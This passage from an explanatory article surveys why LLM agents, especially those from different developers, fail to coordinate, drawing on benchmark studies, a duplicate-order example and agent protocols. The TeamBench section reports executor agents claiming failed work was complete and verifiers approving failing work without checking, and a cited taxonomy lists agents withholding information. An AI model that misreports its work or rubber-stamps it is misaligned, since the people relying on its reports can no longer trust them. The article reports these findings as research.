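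One operator also runs the whole team in most earlier research. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven popular frameworks for agent teams on more than 200 tasks, with help from six expert annotators. It sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. Misalignment includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to its own system, misalignment had a prevalence of 32.3%. The models in the 2025 study included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now very old, so its list of failure types is more useful than any rates from that time. The study also shows that agents can misunderstand each other even when one team designed them all.

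### Pairs from different developers

Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination the simplest kind of cooperation failure, because the agents are all pursuing exactly the same outcome. It can happen when agents choose incompatible strategies, as in the lever game. Agents that learn together may also be unable to tell whose action led to a bad result, and agents that haven't met before may interact too briefly to learn how the others behave.

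They expect such failures to become less common as models get better at communicating and at predicting others, except in split-second decisions or when communication costs too much. Agents also have to recognise that they need to coordinate, which isn't always obvious in an unfamiliar situation.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated a clash of conventions by training one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which the researchers set as pulling to the left. A third model described each traffic scene to both. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both trained models came from OpenAI, and the researchers gave them opposite conventions on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often separate developers would create such a clash by accident.

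Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) paired models from different developers in *The Collaboration Gap*, without deliberately introducing a disagreement. Two agents had to find a route through a six-by-six maze. Each had a map with a random half of the cells hidden, and both had to agree to every move. The agents could describe the maze however they chose. Most of the 32 models tested did clearly worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both half-maps.

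One failure came from a simple clash of assumptions about coordinate order. Two copies of grok-3, a model from xAI, described cells by pairs of numbers. The first gave the row and then the column, without saying so, and the second read the column first. The opening messages did not reveal the mismatch because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), mean the same thing in either order, but after that "(1,2)" referred to a different cell for each agent.

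Both agents ran on the same model, so a common origin doesn't guarantee common assumptions, though it does seem to make disagreement less likely. After allowing for the models' strength and other factors, the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower for pairs of copies than for pairs of different models. If half of the mixed pairs disagreed at some point, for example, 37.5% of the pairs of copies would.

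More disagreement did not always lead to a worse result. In one mixed pair, Google's gemini-2.5-flash wrongly rejected a legal move proposed by grok-3-mini, which then went back over the map with its partner until they agreed. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4 scored higher with a partner from Google or OpenAI than either model in the pair did with a copy of itself, although the margin was within the statistical uncertainty. But gemini-2.5-flash-lite and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other.

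Which agent spoke first also mattered. OpenAI's o3 usually began by specifying a coordinate system, and when it spoke first, a pair of o3 and gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When gpt-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly imitated its vaguer style, and the average was 0.62. The first speaker effectively sets the convention, so a good first message is an easy remedy.

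In August 2026, Sun, Wang and colleagues extended this approach to 32 kinds of puzzle in *The Collaboration Tax*. They mostly paired each of 11 models with a copy of itself, but also paired OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano with three stronger models. Two copies of gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.352 on average.

| Partner of gpt-4.1-nano | Partner with its own copy | Mixed pair, depending on who began |
|---|---|---|
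| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.869 | 0.731–0.732 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.932 | 0.706–0.756 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.802 | 0.718–0.728 |

Every mixed pair scored much higher than the midpoint between its two models' own scores (0.61 for the pair with Claude Sonnet 4.5). Gpt-4.1-nano scored no higher when paired with GPT-5, which has the same developer, than with the other two models. One same-developer pair is too few to show whether sharing a developer matters.

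Failures typically began when an agent made a claim that neither agent's information supported, or didn't ask its partner for a missing fact. Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompts of paired copies: stick to stated facts, ask for what is missing, combine both views before answering, and check the result. This recovered about 38% of what the pairs had lost by working together. The loss was smaller for more capable models, as Hammond and colleagues had expected.

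*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) has the largest mixture of developers. A planner read the requirements, an executor wrote the code and a verifier approved or rejected it, and software enforced these roles. Any of three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, could fill each role, and *TeamBench* tested all 27 combinations on 25 tasks.

Over three runs of 25 tasks each, a team with a Google planner and two Anthropic agents passed 20 times (26.7%), while an all-Anthropic team passed 17 times (22.7%). The mixed team cost about half as much. There is no sign in these results that mixing developers hurts, but the ranking of teams changed a lot between runs, and the results are too noisy to show that mixing helps.

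The verifiers did far more damage. When they gave a verdict on work that failed the tests, they approved it 49% of the time. Some approved without looking at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the job was complete. A verifier this lax would cause problems when paired with almost any agent, so this is better described as a fault in one agent than as a clash.

All these tests mixed different models, but the researchers wrote the instructions and provided the tools for both sides. Commercial agents built by separate companies would also differ in how long they wait for a reply, what they remember and what they may do without asking their users. No published experiment seems to have tested those differences between rival products.

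### A simulated market

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is closer to how commercial agents would meet, because its agents represent different parties. In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues had customers' agents search for fictional Mexican restaurants and building contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The best models nearly reached the optimal outcome when the search results were ideal, but outcomes got much worse as the market grew. The published summary doesn't report trades between different developers' models separately.

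Every model tended to accept the first offer it received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. Taking the first acceptable offer saves time and does little harm if good and bad businesses reply equally fast. But once developers notice the pattern, they have a reason to make their agents reply instantly. If they do, an early offer shows only which agent is quickest. Similarly, high trading volume stopped being a sign of willing buyers on 6 May 2010.

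### One purchase, three orders

Ordinary behaviour can be enough to cause a clash over retries. Suppose a company's purchasing agent, A, has to buy 20 chairs at $150 each from a supplier's agent, B. Messages sometimes get lost, so A's designers have it resend a request after 30 seconds without a reply, up to three times. B's designers have it treat each message as a new order, since good customers often buy the same thing twice. B normally answers in ten seconds, but today the warehouse system is slow and each order takes 70 seconds.

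| Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the order | Opens order 1 and checks stock |
| 30 s | Has no reply; resends | Opens order 2 |
| 60 s | Has no reply; resends | Opens order 3 |
| 70 s | Receives a confirmation and closes the task | Confirms order 1 |
| 100 s | Ignores a message about a closed task | Confirms order 2 |
| 130 s | Ignores another | Confirms order 3 |

The supplier ships 60 chairs and charges $9,000 instead of $3,000. A's log shows one successful purchase, while B's shows three successful orders. Each rule is sensible with a different counterpart. A's retries would be harmless if the supplier recognised repeated orders, and B would have no trouble with a customer who telephoned to ask about the delay.

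A can't solve this by changing how long it waits, because when no reply comes, it can't tell whether the order or the reply was lost. If it never resends, some chairs never arrive. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, A sends an average of 1 + 0.05 + 0.05² + 0.05³, or about 1.053, orders per purchase, which is roughly 526 surplus orders per 10,000 purchases. Delays also tend to cluster. When B is slow for everyone, each customer's agent may send four orders instead of one, which slows B further.

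The standard remedy is a unique request number:

1. A's software creates a number for each intended purchase and saves it before sending anything.
2. Every retry carries the same number. A second purchase that A really wants gets a new one.
3. B's software looks up the number. If it is new, B records it and opens an order in a single step, so that two copies arriving together can't both get through. If B already has the number, it replies with the status of the existing order.
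4. If a known number arrives with different contents, B opens nothing and reports the mismatch.

At 30 seconds, B would reply that it was still working on the order, and the company would get its 20 chairs. In effect, A guarantees one number per purchase, and B guarantees at most one order per number. They also have to agree on how long B keeps the numbers. If B deletes them after a day and A retries after a weekend, the retry creates a duplicate order.

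A language model that writes each retry afresh might change "20 chairs" to "twenty black office chairs" or make up a new identifying number, so ordinary software should create the number and resend the original text. The number also doesn't prevent a duplicate order if A stops waiting and buys the chairs from another supplier, whose software has no record of the first order. A would first have to cancel the order with B and get confirmation.

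B's model could ask A whether it meant to order twice, which neither of the two bookselling programs could have done. This would catch many duplicates, including some that request numbers would not. But it only works if A answers, and the agents in CooperBench often left direct questions unanswered.

### What the protocols leave open

Several companies have published protocols that let agents from different makers connect. Bansal and colleagues describe the main ones:

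| Protocol | What it standardises | What it leaves to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic | How an agent calls software tools | What a tool does if an agent calls it twice |
| Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google | How agents exchange messages directly | How an agent responds to a late or repeated message |
| Agent Payment Protocol (AP2), from Google and over 60 organisations | Signed permissions, called mandates, for an agent's payments | How the agents decide what to buy |

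These protocols let agents exchange messages, which they need to do to coordinate, but they do less to ensure that agents interpret a message the same way. MCP, for example, builds on JSON-RPC, a message format in which each request carries an identifier so that the sender can match the reply to it. The identifier applies only to that request, so a retry of the same purchase may well carry a new one. Any of these protocols would also have delivered the grok-3 agents' coordinates intact. A stricter format with separate fields for "row" and "column" would have prevented the mix-up, but somebody has to write such a format for each subject.

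AP2 could limit the damage in the chair example, much as a price ceiling would have done for the booksellers. If the mandate covered a single payment of $3,000, the second and third charges would fail, but B might already have packed the chairs.

Davidson and colleagues doubt that protocols can be enough. They argue that nobody can define one in advance for every situation, and that nobody can force agents under different owners to follow it. The first point is convincing, but the second is too strong. A marketplace or payment network can refuse any order without a request number, just as aviation authorities made airlines carry TCAS. The argument about enforcement applies better to two agents that exchange emails with no platform between them.

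New features raise the same problem. In the protocol Bansal and colleagues designed for their marketplace, agents look up the available actions while they run. If the operator adds a "refund" action, it appears on every agent's list without any change to the agents. But a customer's agent could take "refund" to mean money back within a day, while the seller's designers meant credit towards the next order.

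### How far the earlier cases apply

The chair example is as clear a clash as that of the booksellers, and the grok-3 mix-up also fits the definition. CooperBench is harder to classify. The obvious check would be to pair an agent with a human. If that pair worked together just as badly, the problem would be the agent's poor teamwork rather than clashing assumptions. However, the published comparisons are between pairs of humans and pairs of agents. More capable models do better, which suggests that poor teamwork is part of the problem.

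The agents' largest advantage over the cars is time. Skynet tracked Talos for half a second, whereas two purchasing agents can usually take a minute to ask a question. Many of the agents' actions are also reversible. For example, a supplier can cancel an order that it hasn't shipped. Agents that trade at high speed have neither advantage, and agents that send emails can't take them back.

Nobody can look up a language model's assumptions. MIT's engineers could find the threshold of 3 metres per second in Talos's software and change it, but no one has written down whether a model will read "(1,2)" as row first, and the answer may vary between conversations. A developer can estimate how often it will by running many conversations, but must first think to test for it. This is a good reason to put the important guarantees, such as request numbers and spending limits, in ordinary software around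 the model.

As with driverless cars, new versions quickly make test results out of date. For example, *TensorBench* (June 2026), a set of 199 programming tasks, measured how closely two agents' passes and failures matched, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4.6 and Codex 5.3 scored 0.256, while their successors, Claude 4.7 and Codex 5.5, scored 0.046.

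The low second figure is also some evidence against the worry that all models have the same blind spots. There were 31 tasks that both newer agents failed, and about 29 would be expected by chance. But the tasks measured programming skill, and two agents can both write working code while making incompatible choices about an interface.

Shared assumptions can be useful, as when drivers all keep right, which helps prevent head-on collisions. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may predict each other more easily. But some assumptions fail when both sides hold them. Developers have trained most models to assist a person who makes the decisions. If two such agents are arranging a delivery, each may offer a date and wait for the other to confirm, so the delivery never gets booked.
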